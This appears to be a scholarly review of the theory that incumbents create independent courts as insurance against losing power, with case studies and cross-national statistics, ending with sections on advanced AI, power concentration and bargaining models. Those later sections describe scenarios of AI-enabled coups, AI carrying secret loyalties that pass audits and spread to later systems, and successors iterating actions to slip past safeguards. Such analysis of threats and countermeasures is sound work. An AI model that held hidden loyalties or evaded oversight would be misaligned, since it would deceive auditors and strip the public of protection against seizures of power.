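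After the turnover, the court also ruled against the new president, Vicente Fox of the PAN. Fox had issued a decree that would have let private companies sell surplus electricity to the state for public use. Legislators from the PRI and a left-wing party challenged it, and in April 2002 the court annulled it by eight votes to three. This is perhaps the clearest example in these cases of a former ruling party using a court it had created to stop its successor. The appointed court lasted until a constitutional overhaul in 2024 introduced judicial elections.

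Zedillo seems not to have packed the court with loyalists. He chose all eleven of the first justices, but at least four sympathized with the PAN, and the court ruled unanimously against the PRI in several cases. His motives are less clear. *La construcción de la independencia y del poder de la Suprema Corte* (Cortez Salinas and Salazar Rebolledo 2019) lists electoral uncertainty, the search for legitimacy and the makeup of the reform coalition among the explanations that other scholars have offered. The search for legitimacy is a plausible motive for a president who took office after an armed uprising and the assassination of his party's original candidate. Finkel also reports that Zedillo's faction of the PRI accepted that the party might lose power, while hardliners did not.

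### Two bodies closer to regulators

An outgoing government made Chile's central bank independent. Like a regulator, the bank supervises and makes decisions all the time, whereas a court has to wait for someone to bring a case. General Augusto Pinochet's military regime promised an autonomous bank in the 1980 constitution but did not pass the law establishing it until October 1989. By then Pinochet had lost a plebiscite on staying in power, and the opposition was the clear favorite in the December election. Argentina had a similarly long gap between promise and implementation.

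The bank received control of monetary policy and a five-member board with staggered ten-year terms. The constitution barred it from lending to the government, so a new government could not pay for its promises by having the bank create money. The political scientist Delia Boylan reads the reform as an attempt to protect the regime's market-oriented policies from its elected successors.

The regime agreed with the opposition on a board of two members close to each side and an independent president, though it could have filled every seat with allies. The center-left coalition that took office in March 1990 left the bank's autonomy in place. It had its own reasons to do so, since an autonomous bank reassured investors who were nervous about a left-wing government. Annual inflation fell from about 27 percent in 1990 to under 5 percent by the end of the decade.

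The appointments were neutral between the parties, but the bank's mandate was less neutral. It banned lending to the government, which suited the outgoing regime, and later governments could not remove the ban with a simple majority. The regime also reserved some Senate seats for appointed members and kept Pinochet in command of the army until 1998, which was plain entrenchment. Ginsburg's *Courts and New Democracies* describes how courts in some transitions similarly acted as guarantors for departing autocrats.

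In the 2000s every Mexican state adopted a law giving the public a right to government documents, and people could appeal to a specialized body when officials refused a request. Daniel Berliner and Aaron Erlich, in *Competing for Transparency* (2015), compared when the states acted and found that those with stronger political competition tended to adopt the laws sooner. They interpret this as insurance, in which a governor's party that may soon be in opposition opens its own files so that it can later see how its successor awards contracts and spends money.

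Close races could also have led governors to pass transparency laws simply because voters liked them. The strength of the appeals body would help to separate this motive from the expectation of losing power, because a law that only looks good may be enough to win votes, while a governor who expects to be in opposition needs a body that can make the next governor's officials hand over documents.

### Hirschl on Israel and South Africa

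Hirschl argues, partly from the cases of Israel and South Africa, that weakening elites hand power to courts they expect to agree with them. In 1992 Israel's parliament passed two Basic Laws protecting individual rights, and in 1995 the Supreme Court held that it could strike down ordinary laws that conflicted with them. Hirschl attributes this change to a secular elite, mostly of European descent, that was losing ground to religious parties and to voters with roots in the Middle East and North Africa. This elite still had influence in the legal profession, and sitting justices and lawyers held five of the nine seats on the committee that selected judges, so moving disputes about religion and rights into court favored the elite's views.

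This account explains why a weakening elite would trust that particular court, but it is harder to show that the legislators intended the result. One of the two laws passed by 32 votes to 21 in a 120-member parliament, which does not look like a whole elite knowingly transferring power to judges.

South Africa's National Party, which had governed since 1948, long opposed a bill of rights. It came to support one as majority rule approached and it could no longer expect to win national elections. The 1993 interim constitution created a Constitutional Court and protected property rights, which mattered a great deal to a white minority that owned most of the land. Hirschl's reading fits the timing of the party's change of position and the property clause.

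The choice of judges fits less well with the idea that the National Party was trying to entrench its allies, because the party gave its successor a great deal of control over appointments. President Nelson Mandela, whose African National Congress (ANC) had won the 1994 election, appointed the court's first judges, partly from a list drawn up by a judicial commission. The court's first president, Arthur Chaskalson, had been one of Mandela's defense lawyers in the 1960s.

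The ANC's support for the court is also difficult to explain as insurance. The party endorsed a bill of rights in the 1980s, although it could expect to win any free election by a wide margin. Conviction probably played a large part, as did the need for a settlement that the white minority would accept. The court later ruled against ANC governments too. In 2002 it ordered the government to widen access to a drug that reduces mother-to-child transmission of HIV, a ruling that mainly helped poor patients. This single ruling does not refute Hirschl's broader complaint that new constitutional courts have done far more for individual liberties than for the redistribution of wealth.

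### How to tell insurance from entrenchment

Evidence that an incumbent feared defeat cannot show which explanation is correct, because both start from that fear. The tests below are inferred from these cases, not drawn from an established method.

How the first members were chosen is the easiest evidence to check. An incumbent that fills a body with allies whose terms will outlast its own is probably entrenching itself, as Menem did with the Supreme Court. Sharing the appointments, as in Korea, or leaving them to the successor, as in South Africa, suggests that the incumbent wants insurance. But this evidence can mislead, since the court Zedillo selected in Mexico ruled against his party within a few years.

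Rulings are better evidence if the cases are comparable. A neutral court should strike down unfair election rules whichever party wrote them, and should give opposition legislators the same access before and after turnover. Counting each side's victories is not enough, because one government may break the law more often than another. Rulings made while the founders are still in office are also useful, because a body that begins to restrain governments only after its founders leave may be protecting only them.

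The body's mandate needs a separate check, because impartial people can be told to enforce a partisan policy. One test is to ask whether the founders' opponents would want the same body if they were about to lose. Most parties would want a court that hears complaints from any citizen, but a left-wing party might well not want a central bank forbidden to lend to the government.

Drafts and records of negotiations can show what the incumbent would have preferred. Menem's government tried to guarantee itself a majority on the Council before it accepted a Council without one. This suggests that he wanted protection because he feared defeat, but got a neutral body because he lacked the votes for a loyal one. The same reasoning seems to apply in Korea, where no faction could write the constitution alone, and in Mexico, where the PRI needed the PAN. The KMT in 1947 didn't need its rivals' support,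 and it chose a court it could control.

Chile is a partial exception. In 1989 the military government could still pass laws by itself, yet it negotiated with the opposition over who would sit on the central bank's board. It may have reasoned that a board full of its own supporters would be one of an elected government's first targets.

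## Does fear of losing office lead to independent courts in general?

Most of the cases above come from countries that acquired a notable court, so they cannot show how often a government in similar danger refused one. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing many countries over several decades, which requires a numerical measure of judicial independence. They usually want to measure independence in practice, meaning that judges can rule against powerful people without suffering for it. Written guarantees are a poor substitute, since Aydın's *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* found that constitutional protections for judges did not significantly predict how independent a country's courts were in practice.

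The political scientists Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton created the usual measure of judicial independence by combining eight existing indicators into a score from 0 to 1 for each country and year. The agreement between indicators in years that several of them cover helps to estimate scores for years that only one or two cover. The score still depends heavily on outside observers' judgment, so small differences between countries probably mean little.

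### Do independent courts protect former leaders?

Insurance theory assumes that an independent court helps people who have lost power. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, first systematically tested this assumption, using the fates of leaders who left office between 1960 and 2004. Counting rulings against the government would not have worked, because judges may rule that way out of conviction, or hold back because they expect retaliation, and neither shows whether a defeated leader is safe.

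The data come from Archigos, a dataset that identifies each country's effective ruler and records whether that person was left alone, exiled, imprisoned or killed after leaving power. If a leader suffered more than one punishment, only the worst counts. An earlier version of the study, in Epperly (2012), *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, covers the years to 2000 and has up to 1,077 observations. About three in four leaders went unpunished in the year after they left.

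In three versions of the statistical model, the chance of going unpunished rose from between 65 and 77 percent where courts were least independent to at least 97 percent where they were most independent. These estimates hold the level of democracy constant, and some also adjust for income, inflation and economic growth. In the published article, which uses four more years of data, independence was also associated with a significantly higher chance of going unpunished.

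The results vary by type of punishment. The link was strongest for exile. It was weaker for imprisonment, and lost statistical significance once the model included inflation and growth. There was no significant link for killing, though there were only about 50 such cases. This is a slight problem for the theory, because prison is the punishment that courts most directly control. One possible explanation is that leaders who expect an unfair trial flee abroad before they can be imprisoned.

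Epperly suggests that courts could protect former leaders by ruling in their favor or by deterring new governments from going after them, but the data can't separate these mechanisms. They also can't show that the courts caused the difference, because countries with independent courts may also have leaders who commit fewer crimes and successors who are less vengeful. The estimates are also averages. A fair court should convict a guilty former leader, so a leader with a lot to hide can expect less protection from it than the average leader.

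### Do threatened democratic governments have more independent courts?

Courts may protect former leaders without this being the reason current leaders support them. Epperly and Zeng tested this using data on 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, covering over 2,200 country-years (one country in one year). Their measure of demand for insurance, described earlier, combines electoral competition with the past punishment of leaders. They measured competition with an index that rises as opposition parties gain seats in the legislature and is lower when those seats are split among many small parties.

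They compared each country with itself at other times and found that courts were more independent when demand for insurance was higher. Fixed differences between countries, such as their legal traditions, therefore cannot explain the result. Adjusting for national income and the age of the democracy made almost no difference. Their combined measure also fitted the data better than electoral competition alone, which supports their argument that the harm from losing power matters as well as the risk of losing it.

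However, the causation could run the other way. A court that stops governments from rigging elections will make elections closer, which would make it look as if close elections had produced the court. Independent courts also reduce the punishment of former leaders, and this affects the other half of the measure by lowering the measured demand for insurance in the countries with the best courts. This second problem is less worrying because it should weaken the observed link.

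To deal with reverse causation, Epperly and Zeng used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. They needed one for each half of their measure:

- **For the chance of losing office, they used oil production.** Oil revenue lets a government spend money on voters without taxing them, which makes it harder to defeat.
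- **For the harm from losing office, they used the punishment of leaders in neighboring countries.** A president who sees former presidents next door going to prison may worry more about retirement.

They multiplied the two together, after adding 1 to the neighbors' share of punished leaders. In a further test, they added a second instrument that used foreign aid instead of oil.

The estimated effect was large. Moving from the bottom quarter of demand to the top quarter (from 0.37 to 0.57 on the paper's scale) raised independence by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much countries differ. The paper compares this to the change in Botswana's courts between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s. Moving from the lowest demand in the data to the highest would take a country from roughly the least independent courts in any democracy to the most independent.

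These instruments make the causal claim more plausible, but they do not prove it. Oil may affect courts directly, because a government funded by oil needs private investors less and so has less reason to reassure them with impartial judges. Foreign aid sometimes pays for judicial reform. Neighboring countries often share a colonial history or have coups and democratic transitions at about the same time, which could shape their courts regardless of what any leader fears.

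Epperly and Zeng ran the Sargan test, a standard check of whether two instruments give compatible estimates. The result (p = 0.08) fell just short of the usual threshold for concluding that they conflict. But both instruments include the punishment of neighboring leaders, and if that part is invalid, the two estimates could agree and still be wrong. Epperly and Zeng call this a first assessment and say that instrumental variables are no panacea.

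Their competition index may also measure how weak the president is now, as well as fear of losing office. A president who faces a strong opposition in the legislature is more likely to lose the next election, but also has fewer votes to pack or punish the courts today. So judges might be independent because the president cannot attack them, whatever the president expects to happen after leaving office.

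### Autocrats who may lose power

If leaders want independent courts because losing power could harm them, autocrats should want them most. In Epperly's data, which run to 2000, over 40 percent of former autocrats were punished, and almost a quarter went to prison or died. Among former democratic leaders whose countries stayed democratic, only about one in twenty were punished.

Most autocrats who lose power do so in coups or uprisings, so elections are a poor guide to their risk. Davis therefore used data on autocracies from 1960 to 2010 to estimate a leader's risk of losing power in a given year (the hazard rate) from economic crises, civil unrest and the leader's age. Davis chose these factors because the leader can observe them too. Davis then found that autocracies with a higher hazard rate had more independent courts, after adjusting for economic development, the age of the regime and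 the age of the court.

The hazard rate is a better measure than the opposition's share of seats in a legislature that may be a sham, because it is closer to what an autocrat might worry about. But each ingredient could affect courts in other ways. An economic crisis gives a ruler a reason to reassure investors, and Davis notes that autocrats sometimes allow impartial commercial courts for that purpose. Unrest may give a ruler more reason to learn about grievances through lawsuits, another explanation Davis reviews. It may also leave the ruler too busy to control the judges. Age is perhaps the least confounded of the three, although an old autocrat may expect to die in office, and would then need protection mainly for relatives and associates.

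Epperly's dissertation reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. In four decades of data, political competition was associated with more independent courts in non-democracies, and the link was stronger there than in democracies. An autocracy with a real opposition therefore tends to have more independent courts than one without, though this does not mean that autocracies have more independent courts than democracies on average.

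Randazzo and Reid, writing with Douglas Gibler in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, disagree. They argue that insurance theory adequately explains independent courts only after a state has democratized, and that regime type changes how competition affects judges.

### When competition seems to make courts worse

Aydın's study supports a version of that view even among countries with contested elections. It covers 97 countries that Aydın classes as democracies, using each one's average data for 2000 to 2008. It measures judicial independence with a World Economic Forum survey of experts on whether their country's judges were free from political and business influence. On a scale from 0 to 10, Venezuela scored 0.64 and Denmark 9.09. The study counts competition as high when the largest party or bloc had only slightly more seats than the runner-up.

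Aydın then asked whether the effect of competition depended on how well a country protected freedoms such as speech and association. Competition went with more independent courts in countries scoring at least 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale of these freedoms, and with less independent courts in those scoring 0.3 or below. It had no clear effect in countries with scores in between. As competition rose from its lowest level to its highest, the predicted independence of the courts fell from about 6 to about 2 in a hypothetical country scoring 0.2, and rose from about 4 to about 7 in one scoring 0.9.

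The proposed explanation is that governments in weak democracies gain more from interfering with judges and risk less by it. Parties there often depend on a single leader, a few donors or one newspaper, so one ruling can cripple an opponent. Voters may also hear little about the interference if the government controls the media, and may not trust the courts enough to defend them. But governments can misjudge the risk. In 2004 President Lucio Gutiérrez of Ecuador, who had just survived an attempt to impeach him, had 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges replaced. When the new court dropped charges against two former presidents, the public rioted and Congress removed Gutiérrez.

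The finding for weak democracies is fragile. The study compares countries at one time and does not follow them as competition changes, and Aydın acknowledges that it cannot rule out reverse causation. Most countries in the sample scored high on both freedom and competition, so the negative effect depends on a few cases. The country with the lowest freedom score was Cameroon, whose president had been in office since 1982. In *(Re)examining the insurance model of judicial independence across democracies*, Epperly repeated the only existing global study of insurance in democracies, which appears to be Aydın's, and found that its results came largely from classifying countries such as Kazakhstan and Russia as democracies.

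This is a serious criticism of Aydın's claim about democracies. But if the countries in question are really electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are far from fair, competition may still damage courts in that kind of regime. The positive finding for established democracies also has limits. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, points out that politicians in several of these democracies have recently tried to limit courts whose rulings they disliked, and that the courts sometimes lost.

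### Why a weak government might press judges harder

Popova's *Judges and Politicians* gives the fullest account of how political competition could damage courts, a theory it calls strategic pressure. The theory applies only to regimes between established democracy and established autocracy, and it has three parts.

The first is that a government close to defeat has more use for obedient judges, as already described. They can keep rivals off the ballot, decide disputes over campaign money or polling stations in its favor, and convict the opposition's donors of tax evasion. A secure government often has easier methods. After its party won the 2003 parliamentary elections, Vladimir Putin's government changed the rules for registering parties. According to Popova, this eliminated Russia's liberal parties before the next vote, so the government had little need to fight them case by case in court.

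Second, a politically weak government can put pressure on judges almost as easily as a strong one. A weak government may lack the votes to rewrite the constitution, but it does not need a broad coalition to cut a court's budget, withhold a judge's housing benefits or send the tax police.

Third, more cases become political when an election is close. A dispute between two companies matters to the government if one finances the opposition. Officials then pressure more judges, and each judge who considers resisting has to worry about being the only one to do so.

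Popova also explains why the promise of protection later may not persuade such a government. In an established democracy, politicians expect further elections under roughly the same rules. In a new or unstable one, they may doubt that the regime will survive or that their opponents will respect the courts. Some also protect themselves by collecting compromising material about their rivals, which they can threaten to release.

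The theory is about ordinary lower courts, whereas most research on judicial independence as political insurance concerns constitutional courts. A constitutional ruling binds future governments, so it can protect a party after it loses power, but a trial judge's decision to keep a candidate off the ballot helps the government mainly in the current election. A government could therefore have reason to strengthen its constitutional court and pressure its trial judges in the same year.

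Popova's main evidence comes from only Russia and Ukraine, and Epperly's dissertation reports the opposite pattern across 27 postcommunist countries, where more competition went with more independent courts over 15 years of data. Both could be right, because a national rating could easily miss pressure on local judges in election cases. Epperly's data are better evidence of what is typical, but Popova's comparison shows more about how judges behave when politicians badly want to win a case.

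### Independence that nobody intended

Courts may also gain independence when politicians are too divided to act. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* (Boston, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the Defense of Marriage Act, a 1996 law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. The Democratic Party opposed the law in its 2008 platform and held 59 of 100 Senate seats and 256 of 435 House seats in 2009, but a repeal bill died in a subcommittee. Campaigners went to court instead, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down part of the law.

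They explain such cases with a model of three legislators and a court that favors a reform. In the simplest version, two of the legislators belong to a faction that may support the reform, and one of them is deciding whether to vote for it. The vote is worth casting if

*π* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *u*] − *κ* ≥ *u*

where *π* is the chance that the other member of the faction also supports the reform, *q* is the legislator's chance of re-election, and *κ* is the political cost of the vote. Passing the reform and keeping the seat is worth 1. A reform that comes from the court, or that passes before the legislator loses the seat, is worth the smaller amount *u*.

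To take invented numbers, let *π* be 0.8, *u* be 0.5 and *κ* be 0.21. A legislator with a 90 percent chance of re-election gets 0.55 from voting for the reform, which is better than the 0.5 from leaving it to the court. With a 50 percent chance of re-election, the vote is worth only 0.39, so the legislator leaves it to the court. If the faction held all three seats, the vote would be worth 0.51 even to this insecure legislator, because either of two colleagues could supply the second vote. Small majorities and unsafe seats therefore both push decisions toward judges. (The formula gives a failed vote no value, although in the model the court would then pass the reform anyway. Correcting this changes the numbers but not the direction of either effect.)

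The same conditions make it hard for a legislature to punish judges. Boston and colleagues tested the idea on 936 country-years from 44 democracies. Courts were more independent where two randomly chosen legislators were more likely to belong to different parties, and where elections were more strongly contested. Both results fit the model, but they would also fit the explanation that politicians in close races want insurance.

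To separate the two explanations, Boston and colleagues looked at volatility, meaning how much an election changes the parties' shares of seats. If insurance theory was right, they expected judicial independence to rise with volatility, but they found no link. The test is weak because it had only 55 observations from 14 European countries. Volatility also measures what happened at an election, whereas insurance depends on what politicians expected beforehand. A landslide may hurt the courts, since it can give the winner enough votes to attack them. Boston and colleagues do not treat the result as evidence against insurance theory, and they did not test whether politicians intended their courts to be independent. They suggest studying when legislatures pass laws that protect judges, because such laws would at least show a deliberate choice.

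Judges' own motives can also affect how they rule. Popova discusses work by Gretchen Helmke, who found that Argentina's Supreme Court justices tended to rule against governments that were about to fall, to distance themselves before the next government arrived. A national rating would show this as greater independence just when the incumbent was likely to lose, even if the incumbent had done everything possible to prevent it.

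### Can these findings be reconciled?

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different courts and using different signs that a government might lose.

| Study | Sign that the incumbent might lose | What it says about courts | Link with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epperly and Zeng | Opposition strength in the legislature, combined with past punishment of leaders | National score, democracies | Positive |
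| Davis | Economic crisis, unrest and the leader's age | National level, autocracies | Positive |
| *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* | Small seat gap between the two largest parties or blocs | Expert survey, countries with contested elections | Positive in the freest countries, negative in the least free |
| *Judges and Politicians* | Close elections | Lower-court rulings in Russia and Ukraine | Negative |
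| Boston and colleagues | Large changes in seats at elections | National score, democracies | None found |

The evidence is most consistent for established democracies, where several studies find that courts tend to be more independent when political competition is stronger. Insurance against losing office is a plausible reason, but so is the inability of divided politicians to control judges, and the statistical evidence does not yet show how much each contributes. A government that fears defeat may well have both less reason to attack the courts and fewer votes to do it.

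Findings for other regimes conflict more. Davis and Epperly find that threatened autocrats have more independent courts, while Aydın and Popova find that competition harms courts in weakly established democracies. The conflict is partly due to how regimes are classified. Davis's opening example of an authoritarian ruler who strengthened his courts is Zedillo of Mexico, but Mexico had competitive elections by the 1990s and could be classed as either an autocracy or a weakly established democracy. Classification doesn't explain all of the conflict, though, because Epperly found a positive link in the same postcommunist region that Popova studied.

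A more promising explanation is that an incumbent that fears losing wants courts that would protect it after a defeat, but also courts that would help it avoid one. Which matters more should depend on how much an obedient court can change the election result. Judges can do little to rescue an unpopular government in a country with honest electoral officials and a free press. The temptation to control them is much greater where they can remove the main challenger from the ballot.

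### When an incumbent can still bend the rules

A hypothetical example, not taken from any of these studies, illustrates the trade-off. It ignores discounting and every drawback of an independent court except that the government can no longer misuse it. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance of losing a fair election. Losing office would harm it by 100 units, and an unchecked successor would harm it by another 100. An independent court would prevent half of the successor's harm, so the government's expected loss with the court is 60 percent of 150, or 90.

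If the government keeps the courts obedient, it loses the full 200 when defeated, but defeat is less likely. It does better with obedient courts if they reduce its chance of defeat below 45 percent, since 45 percent of 200 is also 90. An improvement of more than 15 points is therefore enough to make it refuse an independent court, even though it would probably be defeated with one and has good reason to be afraid.

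If the successor would inflict a harm of 300 instead of 100, obedient courts would have to cut the chance of losing to below 37.5 percent for the government to prefer them. A government thus has more reason to accept an independent court when it fears what the successor will do than when it mainly wants to stay in office. But if an independent court would prevent only a fifth of the original harm, because the successor would probably ignore it, the government would refuse it even if obedient courts cut the chance of losing only from 60 to just below 54 percent.

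An incumbent's past conduct matters for the same reason. A government that has jailed opponents on false charges has more to fear from its successor, but less to gain from an impartial court, because a fair trial might still convict its leaders. It may decide that only staying in power will protect it. An independent check should therefore be easier to agree on before an incumbent has done much that a fair court would punish.

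Separating the protection of former leaders from control over how power changes hands should also help. The PRI's 1994 reform did something like this by excluding electoral laws from the court's review, but that leaves the incumbent free to tilt elections in its favor. A country that wants both kinds of protection may need to secure fair elections first, because an incumbent that can no longer change the result has less reason to resist an independent court.

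## What does advanced AI change in the calculation?

Argentina's Peronists and Mexico's PRI both lost the presidency and later won it back. Insurance theory relies on this kind of turnover. The defeated party survives to use the protection it arranged, and the new government has some reason to leave the check in place because it may be the next to need protection. Advanced AI could remove both conditions if the winner of the next contest for power never has to face another. Losing would then do more harm, but the winner would also find it easier to ignore a check. The rivals might also have little time to agree on a check before it became clear who was winning.

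### Why power might not change hands again

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this dependence. The report considers systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can control robots as well as computers.

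A ruler could replace people with AI that is loyal to him alone. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state insists during an international crisis that combat robots obey their commander-in-chief. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little against a ruler with an artificial workforce. He could also replace the people who helped him take power. This suggests that ministers and generals may want a check on their own leader even when they expect their side to win.

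The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced most staff with obedient AI could order that AI to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the generation after that. An army might test these systems, find nothing and deploy them, especially if the company's AI was far more capable than the auditors' own. An oversight body could therefore follow its procedures correctly and still approve systems that would later overthrow it.

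Finally, a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves. Forethought expects rising costs and AI-assisted research to reduce the number of leading projects, and governments may merge those that remain. Once AI does the research, executives and senior officials may be the only people who still need full access. They would have better legal and strategic advice than any court reviewing their conduct, and could hide how capable their systems were.

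These scenarios show how a permanent seizure of power might work, but they give little evidence of how likely one is. Forethought thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) had raised the underlying worry before the report, suggesting in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of elites or the public.

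### Greater harm, weaker protection

Permanence makes defeat much worse for an incumbent that cares about the future. If it values each period at 90 percent of the one before, a harm that recurs forever weighs ten times as much as one that lasts a single period. At 30 percent, it weighs about 1.4 times as much. Losing power forever should therefore worry a party or a state more than a politician who thinks only about the next few years.

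But victory would be permanent too. American parties can refrain from interfering with judges in the hope that their rivals will do the same, because each expects to be out of office again. A winner that will never lose power has no such reason for restraint, since it would bear the limits indefinitely and never need their protection. So although AI could give rivals a stronger reason to agree on a check beforehand, it could also give the winner a stronger reason to break it afterwards.

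Advanced AI would also make it easier for the winner to break binding oversight. A ruler with loyal AI in the army and the civil service might survive the kind of riots and congressional vote that removed Ecuador's president after his attack on the Supreme Court. A successor could also weaken a check and shift authority while appearing to obey the law. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that later governments can learn from the procedures that make government AI accountable. A successor could keep revising an action until it passed the inherited safeguards.

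Still, AI does not necessarily weaken checks on power. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, dividing control of military AI among several officials and buying it from several companies. A head of state could not undo all of these safeguards alone, since a government cannot, for example, unilaterally rewrite a supplier's terms of service. Many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts. An army of machines that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect a defeated party better than human soldiers do.

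The net effect on an incumbent's decision is therefore unclear. Under the two-period rule set out earlier, if the harm grows tenfold but the share of it that the check prevents falls to a tenth of what it was, the decision stays the same.

### What is a chance at everything worth?

Uncertainty about who will win can make rivals want a deal. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows who will build the most advanced AI, and that most people benefit less from each addition to their wealth or power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. They would therefore gain from an "insurance-like scheme" that shared out some of the winnings in advance.

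Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models this idea numerically. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Two great powers each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both know this and agree on how likely each is to win.

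Both also have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning therefore has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0. At even odds the average is 2, which is the utility of a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, so both should strongly prefer the split to the race.

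A side with probability *p* of winning will accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4*p*) units. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides have received their minimum:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
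| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to racing only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. Outside that range, the stronger side would rather race than accept half. Some deal is still possible at any odds short of certainty, but it has to favor the stronger side more as that side's odds improve.

These results depend heavily on how strongly the rivals dislike risk. If utility were the square root of resources, which implies less risk aversion, the even race would be worth about 2,550 guaranteed units instead of 100. An even split would then suit both sides only if each had between about a 30 and 70 percent chance of winning. A leader who valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would gain almost nothing from a deal, even if both sides were equally likely to win. Logarithmic utility is plausible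 for a government that mainly wants security and prosperity, but less so for a ruler or movement that wants to remake the world.

### How long can rivals wait?

Forethought argues that the expected surplus shrinks as the rivals learn more. Today's odds already reflect what both sides know, so neither can predict which way the odds will move. But a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Suppose the stronger side has an 80 percent chance of winning and the surplus is about 8,410 units. If new information is equally likely to change that chance to 70 or 90 percent, the average surplus falls to about 7,680 units.

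However, the surplus only measures how much better a deal is than the race, and a later deal could still divide all 10,000 units. Suppose two equal rivals wait until one has a 90 percent chance of winning and then share the surplus equally. By the paper's formulas, the leader would get about 6,990 units and the other about 3,010. Before either knows which of them will lead, that prospect is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 4,590 units or so, only 8 percent less than signing immediately. If they wait until one has won, the prospect is worth 100 units, so most of the loss from delay comes after one rival already has a 90 percent chance.

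With advanced AI, actors who expect to lose power may lose it quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that, once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress will more likely than not happen within a decade. If so, a small lead could become decisive within a few years or even months, while treaties and laws often take years to negotiate.

The stronger side may also prefer to wait, because better odds would get it better terms. Forethought replies that the weaker side can offer a larger share in return for signing now. This works in theory, but the weaker side may struggle to justify to its own public giving up more than half of the future to a rival that has not yet won.

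### Sharing the profits instead

Companies could make a similar bargain through a windfall clause, a pledge to give a large share of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to an earlier model of an AI race. In that model, each firm chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The most careless firms are therefore more likely to win, but a less careful winner is also more likely to cause a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. A windfall clause narrows the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, so firms have less reason to be careless.

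Their main finding is that in races with no clear leader, an early clause can eliminate the disaster risk and still raise every firm's expected payoff. In their example, two firms each regard a rival's victory as half as bad as a disaster. If a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, their formulas give each firm an expected payoff of about 0.58 without the clause, with a 23 percent chance of disaster. If both firms pledge their entire windfall and regard the donation as 30 percent as bad as a disaster, each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.70 and the disaster risk disappears.

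This pledge is demanding because, in the model, an early clause guarantees full safety only if firms give away everything above their ordinary profits. Firms must also like the causes enough. In this example, they would refuse if they considered the donation more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that some firms don't benefit while others pay.

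In the windfall model, firms are also often more willing to sign after learning who is ahead, which seems to contradict Forethought. The results differ because the main gain in Forethought's model is protection against being the loser, which disappears once the winner is known. In the windfall model, much of the gain comes from avoiding a shared disaster, which still threatens the leader. Suppose a leader would otherwise run a 40 percent risk of disaster and considers donating its whole windfall 40 percent as bad as a disaster. It could remove the risk by pledging about 53 percent of its windfall, raising its payoff from 0.60 to 0.79.

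A leader so far ahead that it can already be fully careful has nothing to gain from the clause. Its position is much like that of a governing party that expects to win every election. This suggests that, as its lead grows, a leader will stay interested in a deal for longer if it thinks unsafe AI could destroy it too than if it fears only its rivals.

### The cost of restraint in a close race

Rivals with even odds of winning have the most to gain from a deal, but they are also strongly tempted to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or race towards it. In the model, if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both.

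In the version where the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low, a state that races against an equal but pausing rival has an 82 percent chance of winning under their formulas. The pausing state's chance falls from 50 percent to 18 percent. It therefore mostly gives up a chance of gaining power, much like a government that gives up obedient judges before a close election.

For equal rivals, a joint pause is stable if each believes a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. But a joint race also remains stable until the catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. Between these values, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would race otherwise. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, which is another reason to expect agreement to be easier early on.

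*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also describes the problem as one of trust. It argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race towards it could provoke a war, end in loss of control or concentrate so much power that it destroyed the institutions the winner wanted to protect. A state that accepts this argument should see less value in winning and be willing to give up more for joint restraint.

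### Signing before anyone understands the terms

Forethought considers the main objection to early deals to be that people could sign away resources before they understand what those resources are worth. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold theirs almost immediately for very little. A few insiders became extremely rich. A government could make a similar mistake on behalf of everyone it represents, including people not yet born.

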